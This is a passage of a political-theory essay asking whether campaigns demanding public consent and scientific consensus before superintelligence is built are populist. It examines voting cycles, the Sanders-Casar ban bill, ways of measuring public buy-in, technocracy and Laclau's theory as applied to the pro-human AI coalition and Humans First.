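The Scottish economist Duncan Black had shown in the 1940s how a group can escape such cycles. Suppose the options lie on one scale from fast to slow: build now, regulate, prohibit. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has a favorite point on the scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. If every voter's preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd (to rule out ties), the median voter's favorite option beats all the others. The median voter is the person in the middle when everyone lines up by favorite option, from fastest to slowest.

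In the table, the 32 voters who most want prohibition break this rule. Their second choice is to build now, at the other end of the scale, and their last is to regulate, the middle option. People who want to stop a technology usually prefer strict rules to none. If all 32 had ranked regulate second, it would have beaten build now by 65 to 35 and prohibit by 68 to 32, and there would have been no cycle. The cycle occurs only if at least 16 of the 32 rank build now second, since build now cannot beat regulate with fewer.

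The ranking is unusual but not irrational. Someone who fears concentrated power above everything else might want nobody to build superintelligence, but think that if anybody does, many competing developers would be safer than a few licensed ones under government protection. Dean Ball's warning about a global cartel suggests a similar worry. This voter cares about who controls the technology as well as how fast it arrives, and a single scale can't represent both. Riker believed that politicians who are losing an argument deliberately introduce new issues like this to split the majority against them.

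Riker's historical evidence that cycles are common has not held up well. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's main examples, including American disputes about slavery before the Civil War, and argued that nearly all of the supposed cycles were mistakes about what voters or legislators preferred. Mackie also argued that reasonable voting rules usually choose the same winner, given the preferences people actually have. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn raised a logical objection in 1986. They argued that if votes mean nothing, then a vote that removes an official also means nothing, so Riker's liberalism has the same problem as the populism he rejected.

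Mackie's argument that cycles are rare is the more convincing one. No published poll on superintelligence seems to have asked people to rank all the options, so a cycle is possible, but most people's views on speed probably lie roughly on one scale. Even so, the absence of a cycle would not show that there is a general will. In the version of the example without a cycle, the majority's choice is regulation, which only 33 of the 100 voters wanted most. Regulation is then a compromise that most people can accept rather than the will of a united people.

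### Whether the demand accepts revision

Political theorist Paulina Ochoa Espejo offers a test for populism based on how people speak when they claim to speak for the people. In "Power to Whom?" (2015), she treats the people as a process that never finishes. Its members are born, move, die and change their minds, so any claim about what the people want may be wrong or may soon become wrong. Democrats can appeal to the people as long as they accept that they may be wrong, along with the limits that let others correct them, such as courts and later elections. Populists reject such limits because they think nothing may stand in the way of the people. López Obrador's remark that a victory of the right was morally impossible would fail this test, because no election result could have proved him wrong.

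On paper, the Statement's demand is open to revision. Its signatories want a prohibition "not lifted before" two things happen, so they allow that the public may one day agree. But the Future of Life Institute does not say who would judge whether the public has agreed. If support reached 60%, a campaigner could say that this was not strong enough, and if it reached 75%, that advertising had misled the public. If no amount of support could satisfy the demand, it would not really be open to revision. There is no sign that the institute intends this, and it could prevent it by committing to a procedure and a threshold in advance.

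Some campaigners would oppose superintelligence even if nearly everyone wanted it, because they think it would kill everyone. This doesn't make them populist, since they would be disagreeing with the public rather than claiming to speak for it. It would be less honest to cite public opinion when the polls are favorable and the danger when they are not. The Statement's signatories avoid this by asking for both scientific consensus and public support from the start.

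A permanent ban looks harder to reconcile with revision. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus opposed the Sanders and Casar bill on the day they announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until there are better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it do what people intend. He objects to a ban that is permanent and adopted by only one country. These are good reasons to prefer a different bill, but they don't show that the sponsors reject revision in Ochoa Espejo's sense. A later Congress could still repeal the law, and the sponsors have to face the voters in the meantime.

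### Ways to measure strong public buy-in

If a government adopted the Statement's two conditions as law, an official would have to determine whether the public had bought in. Opinion polls would be the easiest evidence to collect. They reach people who never vote, and pollsters can repeat them every month, so a withdrawal of support would show up quickly. But small changes in wording shift the results, as existing polls on AI show, and respondents often answer in seconds about something they have never considered. Respondents also aren't authorizing anything, just as telling a pollster that you like a candidate isn't a vote for that candidate.

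A referendum would come closest to an act of consent, because everybody answers the same question and a no vote can stop the project. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, and the plant never opened. Austria could safely hold the vote after the plant was built because an idle power station is harmless. A referendum on superintelligence would have to come before anyone built it, when voters would know less about what they were approving. A yes by the same tiny margin would hardly count as strong support. The US Constitution also makes no provision for a national referendum. If one were held, whoever wrote the question would have the power that Riker warned about, because they would choose the two options put to voters.

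Legislation is consent through representatives. Legislators can define superintelligence, attach conditions to a permit and bargain over the details, none of which a voter can do by voting yes or no. They can also revoke the permit. But legislatures sometimes approve what most voters oppose, especially when an industry lobbies hard and the subject is technical.

One American bill connects the Statement's condition to this method. In March 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed halting construction of new AI data centers. A draft from Sanders's office (2026) quotes the Statement, including the words "strong public buy-in", in its findings on why the bill is necessary. In the version that the U.S. Senate (2026) published, the halt would last until Congress enacts legislation "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". So the draft mentions public support as a reason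 for acting, but legislation from Congress would end the halt.

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence for weeks or months and then vote on recommendations. Ireland convened an assembly of 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. They recommended a more liberal law, and 66% of voters then voted to remove the constitutional ban. A Global Assembly on climate change in 2021 had 100 members from around the world, so an assembly can represent humanity in a way a national legislature can't.

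Assemblies may also make Riker's cycles less likely. In 2013, Christian List and colleagues reported that discussion in deliberative polls, which resemble short citizens' assemblies, tended to bring participants' preferences closer to being single-peaked, especially on subjects that had received little public attention. Single-peaked preferences require people to agree on what the disagreement is about, but not on an answer.

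The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has made the strongest objection to giving assemblies the final say. After months of study, the members no longer think like the public they came from. If an assembly approved superintelligence while most people still opposed it, the public would have to defer to 100 strangers, which is not much better than deferring to a few companies. An assembly's approval alone therefore can't count as public buy-in.

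The most sensible reading of the Statement combines these methods. An elected legislature would give permission, since it can set terms and withdraw the permission later. Independent polls would also have to show steady majority support over several years, so that legislators couldn't grant permission against the public's wishes. An assembly could help write the terms. The threshold would still have to be chosen, and the process would cover only one country at a time.

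An international version is harder to design. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as likely to cause human extinction. They offer their draft treaty as an example of the prohibition that the Statement's signatories want. It would ban training an AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is fewer than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Developers would need approval for training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips.

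Scher and colleagues quote both of the Statement's conditions, but they describe a halt that lasts until AI development can continue without catastrophic risks, which covers only the safety condition. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The researchers want few parties to have to approve changes, so that the treaty is easier to adapt. They may be right that no agreement can work without those two governments. But Chinese citizens can't vote their government out, and people in Kenya or Brazil would have no representative on the council unless it expanded to include their countries. The treaty would move the decision from a few companies to a few governments, and whether the public had consented would depend on what each government did at home.

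### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September (S. 5493 in the Senate) defines superintelligence more narrowly than the summary they had released three weeks earlier. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system now counts if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, rather than just matching it, or if it could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition is closer to the Statement's but still broader.

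The pause on "advanced" AI would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, and that a board would give the department scientific and technical advice. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

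This arrangement is very different from a general will. Voters would choose Congress, Congress would create the department, and officials with scientific advisers would grant or refuse permission, so the public's consent would pass through two sets of delegates before reaching a company. Rousseau would have objected to the first set, Congress. The arrangement fits Riker's liberalism quite well, because voters who disliked the results could remove the legislators responsible. Its democratic weakness, if it has one, is that it gives experts and officials a lot of discretion, which is a worry about technocracy rather than populism.

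The sponsors' conduct also suggests that they expect to persuade people. Cappelletti reported that they publicized support from current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Casar also responded to the objection, which he said came partly from the technology industry, that the United States should not impose a pause without an international agreement. He argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk, rather than appealing to the will of the people.

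It is more doubtful that the public would be consenting to what the bill says. Besides superintelligence, the bill forbids systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to hack into computers, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Del Schlangen points out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research. By that description, the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

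This strong objection comes from the idea of consent itself. A patient who agrees to one operation has not agreed to a bigger one. Someone who tells a pollster that nobody should build superintelligence has not agreed to outlaw the software they use at work, so the sponsors can't cite the polls on superintelligence as support for that part of the bill. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, so he may not want the text to reach so far. A committee could narrow the list of characteristics, which is an advantage of making the demand through a legislature.

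In an interview released on 11 November, Casar himself proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress. It would target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones, and he thought some Republicans might support it. As Reason notes, however, the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, so the sponsors would have to define it before anyone could tell what the public was being asked to approve.

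## The requirement of scientific consensus

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that even informed public approval alone would not lift. It also requires "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. A populist would have little reason to add this condition, because it lets a small, highly educated group overrule a public that wants to go ahead. But it invites the opposite suspicion, that the signatories favor technocracy, or rule by experts on the ground that they know the right answer.

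### The four cases

Scientists may or may not agree that superintelligence would be safe, and the public may or may not support it, which makes four possible situations. The table compares what the Future of Life Institute's text implies in each one with the choices of two imaginary people, a pure populist who does whatever the majority wants and a pure technocrat who does whatever scientists consider safe.

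| Situation | The Statement | Pure populist | Pure technocrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consensus, no public support | Prohibition stays | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Consensus, no public support | Prohibition stays | Prohibit | Allow |
| Public support, no consensus | Prohibition stays | Allow | Prohibit |
| Consensus and public support | Prohibition may end | Allow | Allow |

The populist and the technocrat disagree only in the second and third rows. The signatories side with the public in the second row and with the scientists in the third, so neither a pure populist nor a pure technocrat could consistently sign.

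The first row describes the present, which helps explain why campaigners can sound like either. Both the public and the experts currently seem to be on their side, so they can cite them together. In the press release, Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, who follows his claim about 95% of Americans with "and experts want to ban it". Yoshua Bengio wants researchers to "scientifically determine" how to design AI that cannot harm people, and the public to have "a much stronger say". Nobody yet knows which authority the campaigners would follow if the two disagreed.

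The last row reads "may end" because the words "not lifted before" make the two conditions necessary but not sufficient. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore could therefore maintain his moral objection after both were met.

Requiring both scientific consensus and public support makes it less likely that unsafe superintelligence is approved, but more likely that safe superintelligence is blocked. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that scientists and the public make mistakes independently. If superintelligence is unsafe, and there is a 10% chance that scientists wrongly agree it is safe and a 30% chance that the public wrongly supports it, the chance that both approve it is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. If superintelligence is safe, but there is a 20% chance that scientists fail to agree on this and a 30% chance that the public refuses it, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 1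 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%.

People who think that one mistaken yes could kill everyone will accept this trade, while people who expect superintelligence to cure diseases will like it less. The 3% is also too optimistic, because the public gets much of its information about safety from scientists. If people believed whatever scientists told them and supported anything they thought was safe, they would repeat every mistaken yes the scientists gave, and the chance of a mistaken yes would go back up to 10%.

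### Science-related populism

Some populists attack scientists in the same way that others attack politicians. Mede and Schäfer (2020), in *Science-related populism*, adapted the ideational definition to cover them. In science-related populism, virtuous ordinary people with sound common sense face an immoral academic elite, and the two sides compete for two kinds of authority:

- **Decision-making sovereignty** is authority over what researchers study, when, how and with what funding. It includes the right to curtail fields that seem problematic.
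- **Truth-speaking sovereignty** is authority over what counts as true knowledge.

Jair Bolsonaro made a claim of the first kind when, as president of Brazil, he said that legitimate research must bring taxpayers an immediate return. Donald Trump made one of the second kind when he suggested that his "natural instinct for science" was a better guide than the evidence. *Who supports science-related populism?*, a later survey in Switzerland, treats the people, the elite and the two kinds of authority as four separate components, so a reader can look for each one.

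The demand for public consent most resembles the claim to decision-making sovereignty. If the public refused consent, a line of research would stop, and scientists could not overrule the decision. But the public could only veto one technology, and would not choose anyone's topics, methods or funding. Many democracies already restrict research this way, for example by banning human cloning. Mede and Schäfer also say that concerns about the ethical, legal and social implications of biotechnology are not science-related populism. Most objections to superintelligence are closer to those concerns than to Bolsonaro's complaint.

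The consensus condition contradicts the claim to truth-speaking sovereignty, because scientists would judge whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and no majority could outvote them. The remaining two components are also missing, since the Statement contains no praise of common sense and no attack on academics. Americans do not seem to reject scientific authority over AI either, since many told Bryson Gillette that international scientific organizations should decide. Some accelerationists, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, have been much ruder about experts than the campaigners have.

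Many leading AI scientists work for the companies that the campaigns oppose, which complicates the requirement of scientific consensus. Mede and Schäfer distinguish people who reject the scientific method from people who accept it but think that corrupt researchers misapply it. Writers on two right-wing Finnish websites, for example, accused mainstream immigration researchers of suppressing the truth and promoted "counterknowledge" from authorities they preferred. A campaigner who called every company scientist corrupt, and listened only to scientists who shared the campaign's fears, would be acting much like those writers.

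Worrying about conflicts of interest is not populist. Academic journals ask all authors to disclose who pays them, whatever their results. A campaigner who distrusted company scientists only when they were optimistic would be applying a different rule.

The concept also has critics. The short essay *Is There Such a Thing as Science-Related Populism?* (2021) accepts that some opposition to science is populist but warns against applying the term to things that are not. Lello and Bertuzzi (2025) found that opposition to pandemic policies, which many people associate with the populist right, was also widespread in some environmentalist circles. They argue that this shows the limits of explaining such protests as populism.

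### The dispute over Greta Thunberg

The closest precedent is an argument about the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg, who has also appealed to both scientists and the people. In the winter of 2019–20, Erika Bjerström, a foreign correspondent for Swedish Television, said that Thunberg's message was becoming "left-populist". The Swedish media debated this for weeks (Hellberg, 2020). Researchers then studied Thunberg's speeches and came to opposite conclusions.

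*Don't Call it Climate Populism* (Zulianello and Ceccobelli, 2020) is a qualitative content analysis of Greta Thunberg's key speeches, based on interpreting their ideas rather than counting words. It concludes that her message is "far from being a case of populism" and calls it technocratic ecocentrism. Populists put the people at the center and exalt their voice, whereas Thunberg puts the ecosystem at the center and exalts the voice of science. The paper also finds that she moralizes and divides the world into good and evil, as populists do.

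In *Populism as an act of storytelling*, Nordensvard and Ketola (2021) compared six of Thunberg's best-known speeches, given at the United Nations, Davos and climate summits, with four speeches, two interviews and 74 tweets by Trump. They define populism as a kind of story in which a charismatic "truth-teller" exposes an elite that has betrayed the people. They read the material several times and identified the characters and the plot, which moves from an initial situation through a disruption to a new situation.

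In Trump's story, America was great while it could burn fossil fuels freely, but then liberals and foreign competitors used climate policy to cripple it. In Thunberg's, elites ignore the facts and sacrifice the young, and either disaster follows or the people rise up. She said in Madrid in 2019 that hope comes "from the people" and not from governments or corporations. Nordensvard and Ketola conclude that both speakers are populist truth-tellers. They chose the two cases to illustrate and develop a theory, so the study can't show how common such stories are or whether other campaigners tell them.

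The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In an interview with Linköping University (2022), Nordensvard said, "We're not saying that Trump and Thunberg are populists", only that both use a populist narrative. Zulianello and Ceccobelli could accept some of this, since they also found moralizing and a struggle between good and evil.

The bigger disagreement is about science. Nordensvard said in the same interview that Thunberg "doesn't actually talk much about science" and mostly tells a moral story. But one of the speeches in the study includes a calculation based on figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Thunberg said that to have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, the world could emit 420 gigatons of carbon dioxide from the start of 2018, and that fewer than 350 remained by the time of the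 speech. Thunberg trusts scientists to settle the facts, and that matters more than how often a speaker mentions science.

Under the ideational definition, Zulianello and Ceccobelli have the better case. Nordensvard and Ketola's own summary of Thunberg's story blames adults in general for the way they live and consume, and includes ecosystems among the "true people". If most adults share the guilt, the guilty are not a small elite and the people are not pure. But Thunberg's speech in Madrid fits poorly with the view that she is simply a technocrat, because a technocrat would not look to the people for hope.

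*What Does “Environmental Populism” Mean?* (Sconfienza, 2022) reviews the wider literature, which applies the term to everything from right-wing climate denial to environmental movements. It finds that these cases share only very abstract features and recommends speaking of "environmental populisms" in the plural. "AI populism" may also cover cases with little in common, as Dave Karpf's objection to Jasmine Sun's definition suggests.

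Zulianello and Ceccobelli's result helps in judging the consent campaigns because it shows that a speaker can moralize fiercely on behalf of experts. Someone who calls AI executives wicked for ignoring scientists' warnings is condemning an elite but may not care what the public wants. The Statement fits neither study well. It has no hero or villain, so it has little of the story Nordensvard and Ketola describe, and it gives the public a veto, which makes it less technocratic than Thunberg's speeches. Thunberg asked leaders to act on an existing scientific consensus about a danger, whereas the signatories want developers to wait for a consensus about safety that does not yet exist.

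### What populists and technocrats have in common

Caramani (2017) argues in *Will vs. Reason* that the populist and the technocrat in the table both assume society has a single common interest that somebody can discover. Populists look for it in the will of the people, and technocrats look for it through reason and expertise.

Caramani derives several other similarities from this assumption. If one answer is right for everybody, there is no need for parties that represent different interests or for compromise between them. There is also little point in holding leaders to account. Populists think the leader and the people are one, so the people would only be punishing themselves, and technocrats think ordinary people can't judge an expert's work. Neither accepts opposition as legitimate, because populists consider it corrupt and technocrats consider it irrational. Caramani is describing ideal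 types, and real politicians usually mix them with ordinary party politics.

In *Populism and Technocracy*, Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti reach a similar conclusion by examining a leading theorist on each side, Ernesto Laclau for populism and Pierre Rosanvallon for technocracy. They argue that both reject party democracy, in which parties turn conflicting interests into rival programs and fair procedures make a decision legitimate even if it is not the best one.

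In their later book *Technopopulism*, Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti describe politicians who combine populist and technocratic appeals. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, leaders such as Tony Blair and Emmanuel Macron suggested that they could realize the popular will and translate it efficiently into policy. The review attributes this to centrist parties having come to compete over competence rather than over different ideas of a good society.

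A technopopulist case against superintelligence would claim that the people don't want it, that the experts know it is dangerous, and that anybody who disagrees must be corrupt or a fool. Tegmark makes the first two claims in his remark about Americans and experts, but not the third, which is the anti-pluralist one. He also treated Dean Ball as a reasonable opponent in their debate.

### Whether each condition checks the other

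Technopopulists assume that the people and the experts will agree. The Statement's two conditions would matter most if the two groups disagreed, because each could then refuse what the other had approved. The groups would also be answering different questions, since scientists would judge whether superintelligence was safe and the public would decide whether to have it. People might accept that it was safe and still refuse it to keep their jobs, and no scientific finding could prove them wrong.

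Decisions about new medicines work in a similar way. A regulator judges whether a drug is safe enough to sell, and each patient decides whether to take it. Few people would call this a mixture of technocracy and populism. The comparison fails in one respect, since patients decide only for themselves, while a majority that refused superintelligence would refuse it for everyone.

The two conditions therefore let either group block permission, but neither group can overrule the other's refusal. If the public rejected a safe and useful technology because of a false rumor, scientists could only try to change people's minds. This makes the Statement very cautious, but not anti-pluralist, since it treats neither group as illegitimate.

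Caramani's points about parties and accountability are harder to answer, because the Statement mentions no legislature, election or court. If an opinion poll and a panel of scientists settled the matter, people who disliked the result would have nobody to vote out. That would be close to what Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti describe. But a prohibition normally needs a law, and voters can replace the legislators who pass it. Caramani thinks representative government needs a balance of popular mandate, competition and expertise. The Statement covers popular mandate and expertise, and elections would have to supply the competition.

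Asking experts to judge safety is also only a small part of technocracy. Caramani's *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, a study of citizens in nine European democracies, uses three dimensions to identify technocratic attitudes: expertise, elitism and anti-politics. The consensus condition reflects respect for expertise, but it doesn't imply that experts should govern or that politics is a nuisance.

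The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does not require scientific consensus to end its ban. Even if scientists were unanimous, they could end the permanent ban only by persuading Congress, and the pause that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar propose for other advanced AI could end whether or not scientists agreed. Sanders has still appealed to scientists' authority elsewhere. His draft bill on data centers quotes the Statement and attributes it to "artificial intelligence pioneers" and other technology leaders, not to the tens of thousands of other people who signed.

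### Who would certify a consensus

The Statement does not name anyone to decide whether a scientific consensus exists. Its list of signatories can't show whether one does, because many of them are not scientists, and agreement that superintelligence is risky is very different from agreement that it is safe.

An assessment body like the IPCC could judge whether there is a consensus. Hundreds of scientists write the IPCC's reports, and governments approve the summaries line by line. AI already has some similar institutions. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and about 100 experts contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Bengio chaired the report and later signed the Statement, so accelerationists would probably not accept him as a neutral judge of whether its conditions were met.

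A survey of researchers would be more direct. In 2023 Linköping University joined a worldwide project to measure how far scientists agree on pressing questions, so there is some experience with the method. The result would depend heavily on who counted as a scientist. Suppose 500 researchers work at AI companies and 500 work elsewhere, and 90% of the first group and 50% of the second consider a design safe. The combined figure is 70%, which would pass a two-thirds threshold. Without the company researchers, it falls to 50%. Excluding them would remove a conflict of interest, but it would also leave out many of the people who know the systems best.

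Whether scientists can reach consensus also depends on the question they are answering. They could agree that someone could build superintelligence safely without trusting any existing project. But the Statement requires consensus that it "will be done safely", which seems to call for a judgment about a particular design and the people who would build it. If Ball is right that researchers must build large parts of a system to show that it is safe, scientists could not reach that consensus while the prohibition was in force unless the law allowed some of that work.

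Whoever certified the consensus would face pressure from both sides. Tobacco companies paid for studies that made the harm from smoking look uncertain, because doubt delayed regulation. Under the Statement, doubt would instead prolong the prohibition, so AI companies would benefit from making scientists seem more united than they were, and opponents of superintelligence would benefit from exaggerating scientists' disagreements. As with public support, a government could reduce the temptation by setting the procedure and the threshold in advance.

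## Definitions under which the campaigns do count as populist

Mudde and Müller define populism by what a speaker believes about the people. Other theorists define it by how a movement forms, how a leader wins support or how a politician behaves in public. Some of the consent campaigns qualify as populist under these other definitions.

### Laclau's theory

In *On Populist Reason* (2005), the Argentine political theorist Laclau argues that earlier scholars failed to define populism because they kept listing its typical beliefs and supporters. One listed 24 features and then spent the second part of the essay on exceptions. Laclau starts from demands instead, and asks how separate demands turn into a movement that calls itself "the people".

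Laclau gives the example of migrants from the countryside who settle in a shantytown at the edge of an industrial city and ask the local authorities for housing. If the authorities provide it, the matter ends there. If they don't, the migrants may notice that their neighbors have been asking in vain for water, clinics or schools. These demands have little in common except that the same authorities have ignored them all, and people start to treat them as equivalent. Laclau calls demands linked in this way a chain of equivalence.

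For a populist movement to form, people must also see society as divided between themselves and those who refuse their demands, and one name or demand must represent the whole chain. In Poland, the symbols of Solidarity began as the demands of a group of workers in Gdańsk and came to represent a much wider opposition to the regime. Laclau calls such a symbol an empty signifier. The symbol becomes emptier as the chain grows, because it has to cover more demands. He therefore thinks that vague slogans are a normal result of uniting people with different demands, and that critics are wrong to dismiss populists for using them.

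Laclau calls joining a chain a "mixed blessing" for any single demand, because the demand gains allies and lasts longer, but the movement may sacrifice it for the others. The chain can also break. Laclau's main example is Chartism, a British movement of the 1830s and 1840s that sought the vote for working men. Chartists blamed the country's troubles on a corrupt political class. This was persuasive while the government was fighting nearly all of their supporters at once. In the 1840s the state became more humane on housing, health and education. Supporters then had to judge one law at a time, and a theory that condemned the whole state didn't help them much with that.

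### The pro-human coalition

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a much better example of a chain than the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is a poor one because its signatories have many reasons but make only one demand. The Declaration repeats that demand, including the words "strong public buy-in", as one of 33 principles. Others concern children's attachment to chatbots, AI monopolies, faith and family, privacy and companies' legal liability. One principle requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and civic life, which extends the demand for consent well beyond superintelligence.

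The coalition behind these demands is a strong example of populism in Laclau's sense. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 without knowing who else would be there. They included church leaders, union representatives, Trump supporters and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. At least 94% of them approved each principle. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped draft the text, and calls the result a "key demanding coalition". Her union could have pressed for child safety alone, but lawmakers would be more nervous about several unions and churches acting together.

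The coalition also has a common opponent. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the institute's principles in 2017, but this time the institute deliberately invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre contrasting a "movement of ordinary Americans" with "a handful of billionaires and their machines". Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are all "fighting for the same thing". Laclau would probably say that a common opponent unites them.

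"Pro-human" is the broad term that stands for all the demands, but it may not be empty enough to fit Laclau's account of populism. He distinguishes an empty term from an abstract one, which names something the demands share. Workers who fear replacement, parents who fear chatbots and people who fear extinction all worry that machines will take over things humans should do or control. To that extent, "pro-human" describes a common position, and the coalition is less populist in Laclau's sense than it first appears.

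Data centers fit the term less well, because electricity bills and noise have little to do with machines replacing people. The Declaration's principles don't mention data centers, but Humans First, which endorsed the Declaration, has made them its main cause. Its chair is Amy Kremer, a founder of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. In *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*, Parks (2026) reports on a bus tour on which Kremer argued that residents were subsidizing wealthy corporations without having a voice. In *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, Talcott (2026) expected the tour to make close midterm races harder for Republican candidates.

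Joe Allen, who helped start Humans First and once worked on Bannon's podcast, has added religion to the chain. According to CNN, he told several hundred churchgoers that the "tech elite" aimed to replace God with a "religion of AI".

Local protesters often describe the chain themselves. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) reports that nearly 200 Republican and Democratic activists gathered in Virginia to oppose data centers that they blamed on corporate greed. In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the New Jersey organizer Renee Spaziani says the company she was protesting against had "done a significantly amazing job connecting people from all different walks of life".

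### Leicht's case against a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warned safety advocates against this kind of coalition in September 2025, before most of it existed. He points out that most people who want AI regulation have not been persuaded by arguments about losing control of AI. They worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies in general. He argues that a popular movement would have to draw on all these worries, so its message would have to be very simple. He considers the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published about two weeks after his warning, an early sign of this simplification.

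Leicht thinks a simple message would soon be out of date. The policies that would make AI safer change with the technology, but members of a movement tend to see a change of goal as betrayal. He says a movement that had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of about 10^25 training operations, would have been stuck with an unworkable policy by 2025. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. A year later, Sanders and Casar put the same 10^25 threshold in their bill, which gives Leicht's argument some support.

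He also expects more popular causes to take over, until the movement becomes an "everything bagel of populist commitments". Laclau had this sacrifice in mind when he called joining a chain a mixed blessing.

Leicht's other main worry is that support for AI safety will look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill, and he believes opposition to the ban impressed them because it looked spontaneous. Politicians treat 5,000 activists as a sign of what a much larger public thinks. If they learn that an advocacy group recruited the 5,000, they may ignore those activists and then genuine protesters too.

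Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow aims, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. In Laclau's terms, Leicht wants to keep the demands apart so that a government can meet one without dealing with the rest. Encode has since endorsed the Declaration, so Leicht's own example of a separate group has joined the chain of linked demands.

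### What happened to Humans First

Humans First is a good test of Leicht's predictions because safety advocates deliberately built it. Transformer reports that two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026 and that the center gave it a loan. It launched in March with a left wing under the progressive organizer Alexander McCoy and a right wing under Kremer, who had helped organize the rally that preceded the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that, a month after a launch event in New York, it became a conservative group committed to an "America First AI policy". Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left.

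Critics soon alleged that its support was fake. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims that nearly everyone on the group's early Instagram account worked for organizations aligned with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the work on AI safety. Kremer denied taking money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy had supported the center. But she told Transformer, whose main funder is the same philanthropy, that Humans First had not repaid the center's loan, and she wouldn't reveal its size.

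Leicht was therefore right that people would make the accusation, and the loan gives it some basis. The accusation is much less fair to the protesters in New Jersey, because those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name and had come to stop a data center.

The evidence on whether other causes have captured the group is mixed. The group has turned to data centers, as Leicht feared. But in May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them, and Kremer was still lobbying Congress on AI safety in July. So the group has kept its original concern, but now divides its attention between that and the more popular issue of data centers.

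The Future of Life Institute has been more open about its spending. It announced it would spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", which started in five states. Later polls in those states will be a little harder to interpret because they will partly measure the effect of the advertisements. The AI industry is also spending heavily. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political action committees, has reported raising more than $75 million.

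### Replies to Leicht

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates need to work with other causes. In a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, so the issue might never reach the political agenda on its own.

McCoy, then still at Humans First, called Leicht's view typical of the field's "anti-politics". He said that Congress would pass laws on AI anyway, and that the groups with organized voters would shape them. He called concerns such as jobs, surveillance, children and data centers "symptoms", and identified the disease as "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives". Leicht and McCoy describe much the same chain, but McCoy thinks the common opponent is the real problem, while Leicht thinks it will distract people from AI safety.

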